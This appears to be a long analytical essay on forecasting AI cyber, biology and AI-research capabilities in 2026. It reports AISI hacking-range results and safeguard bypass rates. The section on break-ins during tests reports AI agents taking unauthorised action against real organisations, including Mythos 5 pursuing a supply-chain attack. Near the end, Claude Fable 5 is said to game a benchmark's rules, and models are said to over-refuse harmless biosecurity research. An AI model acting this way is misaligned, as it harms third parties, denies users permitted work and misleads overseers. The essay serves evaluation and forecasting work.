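| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

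According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in April. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps, half the total, but never achieved the takeover that an attacker would want.

A failure early in the chain can also hide what a model could do at later steps. In April, Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems. The result revealed little about its ability to attack the equipment. A newer version that AISI tested completed the whole attack three times in ten.

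These two networks had no active defenders, and setting off alarms did not count against the models. AISI designed Zero Energy to be much harder. It spent five months building and securing the network with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Unlike the earlier networks, Zero Energy had no deliberately planted way in.

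AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced the results on 1 December. Both models worked without human help. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier networks. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Its fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50.

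Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 78%. That rate would still be high enough for an attacker who could repeat a failed run for $168.

According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), several conditions made the test easier than an attack on a well-run company. AISI tested the models with their safeguards off. Automated protection was running, but no person or AI responded to its alerts. One standard Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest updates. A setup error also let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

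That error gave the models an extra route, so the results are weak evidence that either model could have broken through the outer layer. However, real companies make setup errors too. They also have real users and neglected old systems, which Zero Energy lacked and which can create more ways in. The lack of human defenders is probably the most important limitation, because a security team that noticed the first failed attempts could block the rest.

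### How well general trends dated the results

A forecaster using METR's general time horizon would have predicted the date of the first takeover quite well. Under the constant-failure model described earlier, a 30% success rate on a 20-hour task corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 11.5 hours. METR had measured a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February. The forecast would have been slightly early, since Opus 4.6 failed all ten times, but Mythos Preview succeeded within about two months.

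AISI has had to make large revisions to its hacking forecasts. In November 2025 it estimated that the time horizon for cyber tasks doubled every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut this to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over the 13 months to December 2026, the time horizon would grow threefold under the first estimate and nearly sevenfold under the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since exceeded the faster trend. AISI also cites results on software tasks that imply a doubling time of 4.2 months, so hacking ability seems to have grown at roughly the same pace as general software ability.

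Zero Energy was more of a surprise. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected it to "hold for a lot longer". GPT-6 Astra always succeeded on it, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed, even though Astra is only four points higher on the ECI, or about three and a half months of progress.

Tests of smaller tasks show a less abrupt change. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, compares the same two models on real software and hardware. Success rose from 15% to 30% on medium challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, but neither model solved any in the top "Elite" group. On longer attack scenarios, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%. Gains of this size can take a model from always failing to always succeeding if they make the last difficult step of one route possible and the model can keep trying. A forecast based on a general index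 can therefore be fairly accurate about the underlying skills and still be wrong about the month in which a particular network becomes vulnerable.

### When developers declared a threshold reached

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach its "Critical" cybersecurity threshold. According to the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi (2026), the rating means a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in hardened systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI delayed public access and added containment measures. It gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating in November, and AISI said in December that its results supported both ratings.

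The announcement came about five months after the first takeover of The Last Ones and about three months before AISI published the Zero Energy results. A developer's threshold can therefore be a useful early signal. The company that sets the threshold also decides whether its model has reached it, but in this case a government body using a different test broadly agreed.

The public doesn't get the version that AISI tested. On OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%. If attempts were independent, someone who tried the same request ten times would still have a 59% chance of getting through at least once. But a long attack requires many answers, and retrying may trigger the stricter limits and closer monitoring that OpenAI applies to accounts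 it considers risky.

Those safeguards don't apply to rival models that anyone can download. AISI found that leading open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Forecasters can use this lag to estimate when attackers will get an ability, provided that open models keep up with the latest jumps in capability.

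### Break-ins during tests

In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta entered real-world systems during security tests, without any criminal directing them. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details, according to Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). AISI also disclosed that agents in one of its routine tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised attack through the software supply chain.

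These incidents show that AI can break into some real organisations with far less ability than Zero Energy required, so average security matters less than the easiest way into the least protected target. They are evidence about AI's behaviour as well as its skill, and they are not a wave of criminal attacks.

### Attacks by people using AI

On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks. Attackers had hit organisations in several sectors using software that lets AI agents do much of the work. One such tool was reportedly used in a breach at the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, 2026).

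The NCSC attributes the rise largely to these tools, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The timing fits AISI's estimate that open-weight models lag by four to seven months, since Mythos Preview was announced in April and that lag would end between August and November. The match could be a coincidence, because the tools were spreading at the same time.

However, the attackers didn't use AI to do anything like what the Astra models did in Zero Energy. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and that the agents' tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The agents worked faster, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. They were also noisy, so defenders could detect them easily, though the NCSC warns that future tools may be stealthier. Similarly, Rodriguez and colleagues found in 2025 that AI mainly increased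 attackers' speed and scale.

Whether an outcome threshold has been reached depends on which outcome the forecaster chose. By November, AI-assisted attacks on organisations with poor security had become common enough for a national agency to report a marked rise. There was no public evidence of frequent attacks in which AI independently finds unknown flaws in well-defended networks, which would match OpenAI's Critical threshold.

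### Counting flaws, attacks and losses

When the NCSC published its annual report, three weeks before its November warning, large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the project behind the widely used Linux operating system had patched more than a thousand in a month. Experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* (2026). The databases compared in the opening section show the same gap between discovery and exploitation.

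This is consistent with the later report of more AI-assisted attacks. AI may be doing work that human attackers used to do, which could raise the AI-assisted share without raising the total. AI agents also find forgotten keys and unprotected connections, which don't appear in a database of software flaws. And the November report covers several more weeks of a fast-changing period.

Losses would be a better measure of harm than the number of attempted attacks, because a thousand failed break-ins can cost less than one successful one. But victims often don't disclose their losses, insurance claims take time to settle, and one very large incident can account for most of a year's total. A forecast of "more AI attacks" is therefore hard to score unless the forecaster specifies in advance whether it means attempts, successful breaches or money lost.

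The NCSC considers it highly likely that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028, and it expects China and Russia to use AI routinely in their cyber operations by then. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (NCSC, 2026) adds that AI will probably make attackers faster and more efficient but is unlikely to change their basic goals.

### How fast defenders can respond

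AI finds flaws for defenders as well as attackers. In a pilot, the British government used AI to search its own systems and found hundreds of possible security problems, some critical. The NCSC plans a £70 million centre to look for flaws across critical infrastructure, and the government has set aside £60 million for the first phase of a national network of defensive AI agents.

An organisation remains exposed to a flaw until it installs the patch. The NCSC found that even hacks linked to foreign states often used flaws for which a patch already existed. If a company installs patches two weeks after a flaw is published, and attackers need a month to work out how to exploit it, the company is safe. If AI reduces the attackers' time to one day, the same company is exposed for 13 days, even though its own security hasn't changed.

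Large organisations also have to patch consistently. A firm with 200 internet-facing machines and a 99% chance of patching each one in time has only a 13% chance of patching all of them. After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC advised organisations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Removing a machine from the internet closes a route for attackers even if nobody patches the machine in time.

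Dave Chismon, a senior technical official at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defence isn't yet mature enough to rely on. An attacker loses little if an AI agent crashes the target's server. A hospital can't let a defensive agent shut down the wrong machine, so it needs tests, approvals and someone to take responsibility. Narayanan and Kapoor expect these same organisational bottlenecks to slow AI's benefits, and here they slow defenders more than attackers.

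In the longer term, the NCSC thinks defenders will keep a structural advantage because they control their own systems and can monitor and change them. Both views may be right, since organisations must spend money and reorganise their security before they can use that advantage. The agency says the advantage "is not a given".

If the open-weight lag stays at four to seven months, downloadable models should match GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability between January and April 2027. Their release would help test whether limited access to capable models is what holds attackers back. If it is, break-ins at well-defended organisations should become noticeably more common soon afterwards. If break-ins don't increase, human defenders, who were absent from Zero Energy, may be stopping attackers, or criminals may have little reason to attack hardened networks while so many easier targets remain.

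## Trials of AI help in biology

An AI agent can carry out every step of a cyberattack by itself, but in biology a person still has to handle the cells, liquids and equipment. The main concern in biology has therefore been uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with AI than with other resources such as the internet. Two studies from February 2026 seem to disagree about uplift for novices. One found that AI greatly improved their answers to biology questions at a computer, while the other found that it made no clear difference to how many completed a demanding sequence of laboratory tasks.

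### Biology questions at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten novices without a science background answered the written questions, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. They typically did one coding task each, either with AI or with only the internet.

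The headline figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), is a ratio of odds. Accuracy itself rose roughly three and a half times, from about 5% to just over 17%.

On a virology troubleshooting test, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it, while experts without AI scored 22%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had up to an hour and a half, so some of the novices' advantage may come from the extra time.

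AI models working alone often did better than novices using them. On a test of molecular biology techniques, the best model scored 49% and novices with AI scored 25%. Many novices evidently failed to get the best available answer from the models, or got it but did not trust it.

The exception was a long virology design task, on which novices scored 53% with AI and 58% without. Everyone doing that task received the key scientific paper. Zhang and colleagues suspect this removed much of the need for AI, which may have helped on other tasks largely by finding the right information. An error in the instructions also makes the scores on this task less reliable than those on the other tasks.

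The study is also limited because most of the questions rest on the work of the same ten people, and everyone knew whether they were using AI. A more fundamental limitation is that it tested whether people could answer questions about laboratory work, not whether they could do the work.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the laboratory work directly. Active Site, a research nonprofit, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use only the internet. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

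Three core tasks represented the main stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The organisers used a harmless virus and kept the tasks separate, so nobody could make anything dangerous. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, so they had to work out which methods and materials to use. The assessors did not know who had used AI. The AI developers had switched off the filters that normally block risky biology questions.

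The table gives success rates and the ratio between them. A ratio above 1 means the AI group had the higher success rate, and an interval that includes 1 is consistent with no effect.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
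| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

The last row shows the main outcome, which five people in the internet group and four in the AI group achieved. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could swing such a result. If two more people in the AI group had achieved it, the ratio would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79.

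The organisers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Forecasters surveyed by Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* had also expected more successes than occurred, with rates of 12% and 27%. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect but provides little evidence about a moderate one.

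The secondary results suggest that AI may have helped somewhat. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group succeeded at cell culture, compared with 63% of the internet group. That difference was statistically significant, although Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without correcting for multiple comparisons. The AI group also mastered cell culture about six days sooner and was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps.

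A statistical model that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI multiplies success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Modest gains can compound, as in Kremer's O-ring model, so a 1.42-fold gain at each of three unrelated tasks would nearly triple the chance of completing all of them. But for the three core tasks in this trial, the estimate was only 1.32, and its interval also included 1.

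Success was concentrated among a few capable people. If success at cloning had been unrelated to success at virus production, about two people in each group would have completed both, but four did in one group and five in the other. This matters for security because an attack needs only one capable person to succeed. A trial that measures AI's effect on the average novice fairly well can still provide little evidence about its effect on the most capable 1%.

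### Bad advice or clumsy hands

Hands-on skill may have been the bottleneck, which would explain the gap between the two studies. AI can explain a technique, but a novice still has to keep cells free of contamination and notice when they look unhealthy. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. People who used AI more did no better at cell culture. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to see AI as less useful, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

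The cloning results seemed to confirm this explanation. Sixty people in the AI group asked for materials, and 56 of them appeared to choose correctly, but only 12 produced the right result. That implies a 21% success rate after planning, so most failures seemed to happen during the lab work.

In November 2026, researchers from RAND and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio published a different account, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). They and a colleague had checked the participants' notebooks and conversations with AI. Many of the 56 had asked for several DNA pieces, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones. In their final attempts, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination and another four used the wrong method. Those 31 would have failed however skilled they were, so only 29 could have succeeded.

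Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about double the earlier figure. Participants could have worked out the right materials and method entirely on a computer, but the models often gave them wrong answers. Hong and colleagues had noticed such errors too, but the recount shows how many failures those errors could explain.

If better advice had given all 60 a workable plan, and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the cloning task instead of 12. That is 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the internet group. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because people who missed a planning error may also have been worse at lab work. A fair comparison would also need the same adjustment for the internet group. Even on this estimate, about 35 of the 60 would have failed despite having a workable plan.

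According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that the 2025 models made, and they handle badly written questions much better. The second improvement may matter more because novices often don't know what to ask. The strongest model available in the trial was GPT-5, which participants could use only for the last two weeks. The best models of November 2026 score about 24 points higher than GPT-5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

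If bad advice was part of what held novices back, general progress in AI may already have removed that part of the bottleneck, without any advance in robotics or training. A weakest-link forecaster who had named hands-on skill as the bottleneck would have expected better models to change little. Only another laboratory trial can establish how much more often novices succeed with the better models.

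While planning an earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) found that one version of ChatGPT kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. This practical obstacle seemed to disappear when they switched to a better model, o1.

In the pilot, three of five novices with o1 completed a three-day procedure on harmless bacteria at their first attempt, compared with one of five who had only the internet. Even if AI had no effect, a gap at least that large in AI's favour would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped people who got stuck, and the published totals for second attempts don't add up. The pilot usefully shows how to run such a study, but it is very weak evidence on the size of the effect.

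### How long laboratory skill takes to learn

Biosecurity experts have often cited tacit knowledge, or skill that is hard to put into words, as a natural barrier to misuse. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four SecureBio colleagues, 2026) argues that the term lumps together skills of very different difficulty. It estimates that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, that learning to follow a whole protocol reliably takes weeks to months, and that diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience.

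They think the simplest form of biological misuse requires only the basic skills, so treating inexperience as a safeguard is a mistake. They note that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022 and that about 7,500 students, some still in school, enter an international bioengineering competition each year.

Those numbers show that many people can learn laboratory work, but most of them had teachers, working equipment and colleagues to ask. An attacker working in secret might have none of these. The Active Site trial is better evidence because its participants worked alone. Its results partly support each side. More than half of the internet group learned cell culture within eight weeks, even though the work depends on careful technique and visual judgement. Fewer than one in five succeeded at either of the harder core tasks.

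Eight weeks is also a short time for someone determined to cause harm. The five people who completed all the core tasks without AI show that inexperience doesn't stop everyone, and some of the others would probably have succeeded with more time. Jia and colleagues are therefore right that inexperience is a weak safeguard by itself. But inexperience still reduces the number of people who could succeed, and a large reduction is valuable.

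### Help for people who already have the skills

Trials with novices may miss how much AI can help people who already have practical skill. Suppose a project needs both practical skill and specialised knowledge, and the lower score limits the result. A novice scores 0.2 on both, while a trained biologist from another speciality scores 0.9 on practical skill and 0.3 on the specialised knowledge. If AI raises both people's knowledge to 0.9, the novice's result stays at 0.2, while the biologist's rises from 0.3 to 0.9.

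Novices far outnumber trained biologists, and very few of either want to cause an epidemic, so the example doesn't establish which group poses the greater risk. It shows that AI can have a small effect on novices and a large effect on experts. A co-author of the Active Site trial, writing for METR, says the trial directly addressed only the threat from novices. Trials of expert teams would be much harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success at original research is hard to define.

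Developers have started to test abilities that would matter more to experts. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes several new tests in OpenAI's safety report for GPT-6.2 Astra. One uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics to test whether the model can predict if an experiment will support a hypothesis. Another has the model invent methods in computational biology and grades them on how well they work and how original they are.

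OpenAI also had two leading experts on pandemics use a version without safeguards to look for ideas about new biological threats. They concluded that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". This is reassuring, but they were told to use short, open-ended prompts, as an attacker without specialised knowledge would, so the exercise is weaker evidence of what an expert could achieve by working with the model for months.

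Another test, by Sequitur Research, covers nearly a whole workflow. In a simulated laboratory, the model had to plan several weeks of work on harmless organisms, operate the instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, without human guidance. If AI could do this in real automated laboratories, a user's lack of manual skill would matter much less. But few attackers would have a facility as advanced and well funded as the simulated one, and OpenAI says it has not yet decided what result would be worrying.

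### Materials, equipment and DNA orders

The Active Site trial left out two stages a real attacker would have to complete, which are obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Its participants chose from a stocked inventory, worked with expensive instruments and could send samples away for analysis. The success rates of 5% and 7% therefore apply only to people who already have materials and a laboratory. If only one person in ten could complete those two stages, at least nine in ten would still fail even with perfect AI advice on everything else.

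Companies that make DNA to order are one point of control. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, compare orders with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. A better chatbot doesn't change a company's decision to refuse an order. However, membership is voluntary, and the protection is only as good as the least careful supplier, as with the sea wall in Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule. AI could affect screening indirectly, by helping either the people who try to evade it or the companies that do it.

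Controls on materials work best against people without institutional connections. A trained biologist with a laboratory job may already have equipment, suppliers and a plausible reason to order. This is another reason AI help may matter more for experts than for novices. Governments can also reduce the risk without slowing AI, for example by requiring every supplier to screen its orders.

### Safeguards that came before the laboratory evidence

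Anthropic strengthened its biology safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a set of stricter protections against misuse and theft of the model. This was five weeks before the Active Site trial began and nine months before its results came out. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's own trials, in which novices did notably better at tasks related to acquiring biological weapons, contributed to the decision. Those trials tested more than the model's knowledge, but they did not show that anyone could complete the laboratory work. Anthropic said only that it could no longer rule out that the model needed the protections, and did not claim to have shown that the model was dangerous.

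OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent in July 2025, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Both companies therefore acted mainly on their models' knowledge and usefulness for planning, before a large trial had tested a laboratory workflow.

Knowledge tests had been useful mainly for ruling out danger, because a developer could argue that a model added little if it did worse than experts. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was outperforming 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, so developers could no longer use the tests to make that argument. But high scores did not show that a novice would succeed in a laboratory with a model's help.

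Trials are too slow to fill this gap for every release. METR's writer says the Active Site study took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and that developers released four new frontier models while it ran. He proposes repeating such trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests. He also advises developers to build safeguards before a trial shows they need them, because the filters take months to develop.

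A general capability index could have predicted quite well when models would pass the knowledge tests, and so roughly when developers would apply these safeguards. But it would have poorly predicted how many novices could complete the work in 2025.

Acting early also hinders legitimate scientists. While checking his review *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner had to stop using AI agents because nearly every model refused to help with the subject. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tests models on 542 questions, some dangerous and some harmless. One Anthropic model's score for answering harmless questions rose from about 37% to 57% in early November. Refusal rates can evidently change a lot after release, so a test at launch isn't enough to judge how well the safeguards work.

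Open-weight models make refusals less effective. In September 2026, bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* compared answers to a routine research question about preparing clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer. The expert who wrote the question gave two open-weight models 85% each and the older Claude Opus 5 75%, and one of the open-weight answers cost five cents. One harmless question, marked by its writer, can't show how these models handle dangerous requests. But if open models give good advice on those as well, refusals by closed models will mostly inconvenience researchers, and preventing misuse will depend more on controls on materials.

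## Automating AI research

AI research is a domain with its own tasks and bottlenecks, but automating it could change the forecast for every other domain. If AI speeds up its own improvement, a process usually called recursive self-improvement, the trends that aggregate forecasters extrapolate will steepen. Better AI may also remove bottlenecks that weakest-link forecasters expect to last for decades. Coey points out that Jones and Tonetti's growth model can't represent this process because it doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that a sudden acceleration would leave less time to put safeguards in place.

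### Amdahl's law and the research laboratory

Computer scientists use Amdahl's law to work out how much faster a whole program runs when one part of it speeds up. It applies equally well to a research project:

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

Here *f* is the share of the original time spent on the improved part, and *s* is how many times faster that part becomes. If 90% of the work becomes instantaneous, the project is 10 times faster. If that 90% becomes 10 times faster, the project is only about 5.3 times faster, and the unchanged 10% now takes up more than half of the time.

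In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones, a different economist from Charles Jones, applies similar reasoning to a laboratory with a fixed budget. Amdahl's law is a weighted harmonic mean (*p* = −1). Benjamin Jones also cites estimates of *p* from hundreds of scientific and technological fields. The typical value is about −1, though these estimates come from differences between the people on a team, not between machines.

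Suppose machines of all kinds account for a third of the laboratory's spending and become infinitely productive. Under Amdahl's law alone, research would be 1.5 times as fast. The laboratory could also spend the machines' third of the budget on the remaining work, which multiplies the speed by another 1.5, for a total of 2.25. If AI does half of the machines' work, and microscopes and other equipment do the rest, infinitely productive AI makes research only 1.44 times as fast.

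AI can also take over tasks from people. The table shows how many times faster research becomes at *p* = −1 if machines start with half of all tasks and a third of spending.

| Share of people's tasks that machines take over | Machines 10 times as productive | Machines infinitely productive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 4 |
| 50% | 4.1 | 9 |
| 90% | 14 | 225 |
| All | 22 | No limit |

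In this model, progress cannot speed up tenfold until machines take over about half of the tasks that people do now, however intelligent they are. The figures also describe only the initial effect, and progress would slow again if ideas became harder to find.

Benjamin Jones expects large differences between fields. Pure mathematics and software design consist almost entirely of thinking, while drug development and particle physics depend heavily on experiments. AI research falls in between, because its experiments run on computers but need many of them.

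### Unlimited researchers, limited chips

If AI supplied unlimited researchers but the number of chips stayed the same, most of those researchers might end up waiting for a chance to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the speed at which algorithms improve as

$$\dot{A} = c\,A^{\phi}\,F(K,L)^{\lambda}, \qquad F = \left(\gamma K^{\,p} + (1-\gamma)L^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

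*A* is the quality of the algorithms, *K* is the computing power available for research, and *L* is research labour, including copies of AI once AI can replace researchers. *F* is a weighted generalized mean of computing and labour, with *p* = (σ − 1)/σ as before, and *c* and *γ* are constants. If φ is below 1, each percentage improvement is harder to find than the last. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating each other's work.

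Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so *L* grows with *A*. If σ is below 1, the extra labour can raise *F* only to a fixed ceiling. Progress could then explode only if φ were above 1, in which case a fixed team of human researchers would eventually cause an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible. If σ is above 1, labour can replace computing, and progress explodes whenever φ + λ is greater than 1, which they consider possible.

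One estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing, is based on 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. It compares changes in wages and computing prices with how much of each input the companies used. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought so much more of it per employee that the estimate was 2.58, which would make labour a good substitute for computing.

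However, frontier models also grew, so testing an idea at close to full scale took more computing power. When Whitfill and Wu counted the near-frontier experiments a company could run, instead of measuring its raw computing power, their estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless they can run more experiments.

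The estimates conflict because the price of a unit of computing fell sharply, while the price of a frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Neither estimate is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research computing was always a third of training computing. This assumption implies that the number of possible frontier experiments never changed, and it puts training computing on both sides of the regression that produced −0.10. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's experiments in 2024 used nine times as much computing as its final training runs. The ratio's size wouldn't affect the results if it had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

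People who expect a rapid software-driven acceleration reply that abundant researchers could choose experiments more carefully and test ideas on small models. If a lab can learn as much from experiments a thousandth of the usual size, it can run a thousand times as many. In Whitfill and Wu's model, though, a one-off gain like this doesn't remove the bottleneck, so AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments. Small experiments may also miss the most useful improvements. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms for pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, became 2.5 times as efficient each year at frontier scale but only 1.5 times at small scale.

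Another reply is that the number of chips won't stay fixed. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates a chance of about 50% that better software alone could sustain accelerating progress, 65% for better chip technology alone, and 80% for greater chip production alone. These estimates are judgements. An acceleration that requires new chip factories would give governments and developers more warning than one that needs only software.

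### How progress could explode despite bottlenecks

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks whether AI progress could explode while people still do some of the research. Most models of a software-driven explosion start from the moment AI can do all of it. He holds the number of chips and human researchers fixed and tracks α, the share of research tasks AI can do, and efficiency, the amount of research a given number of chips can do on those tasks. Research tasks are poor substitutes for each other, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.61.

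If efficiency were unlimited, the tasks that still need people would limit total research to

$$L \times \left(\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

where *L* is the number of human researchers. When AI can do 90% of tasks, this ceiling is about 370 times what people could do alone, and at 99% it is about 130,000 times. The ceiling is much higher than Amdahl's law suggests because all the human researchers can move to the few tasks that still need them. Progress can therefore explode even if AI never takes over every task, as long as the human share shrinks fast enough.

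Chips also limit research, because the total can't exceed the work of the human researchers plus the AI researchers that the chips can run. If AI learned to do more tasks but became no more efficient, the lab would have to spread the same AI workforce over more work, so efficiency has to rise quickly too.

According to Tadepalli, progress keeps accelerating if each doubling of cumulative research more than doubles both AI's efficiency and the ceiling set by human tasks. From METR's time horizons, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. On that estimate, each doubling of research produces about 3.45 doublings of the ceiling. It produces only 1.07 doublings of efficiency, just above the threshold of one, because AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year while the leading labs' staff grows about 2.4-fold.

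Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, though he warns against treating this as a probability. The model leaves out the computing needed for experiments, so a shortage of chips could still stop an acceleration that the model allows. It also assumes that METR's tasks have the same mix of lengths as real AI research. As described earlier, Davidson and colleagues reached a similar result for the whole economy.

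Cunningham and colleagues base a similar test on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if one more point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%. In spring 2026, Anthropic engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive, after a rise of 16 points since early 2025. That is about 9% per point, whereas 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

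Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is probably too high, which would put the real figure even further below 15%. But the 15% threshold assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, and Cunningham and colleagues also cite a more recent estimate of ten times. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7%, which the engineers' estimate would meet. The arithmetic helps identify which numbers matter, but it can't yet establish whether AI progress has begun to sustain itself.

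### AI as engineer and as researcher

AI does best at research tasks where a computer can score every attempt. One such task is training a small image classifier to 94% accuracy as quickly as possible on a single chip. According to *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, Claude Fable 5 set the best result but exploited loopholes in the rules.

*An apple picking model for AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares improvements of this kind to fruit on the lower branches. In one example, an AI system made a chip program used by the protein-structure model AlphaFold more than 15% faster than the best human versions. The AI's strategy was similar to the one used in the human versions but was "executed better". In contrast, people did original research to develop Muon, a training method that cut the time needed to train a small language model by 21%.

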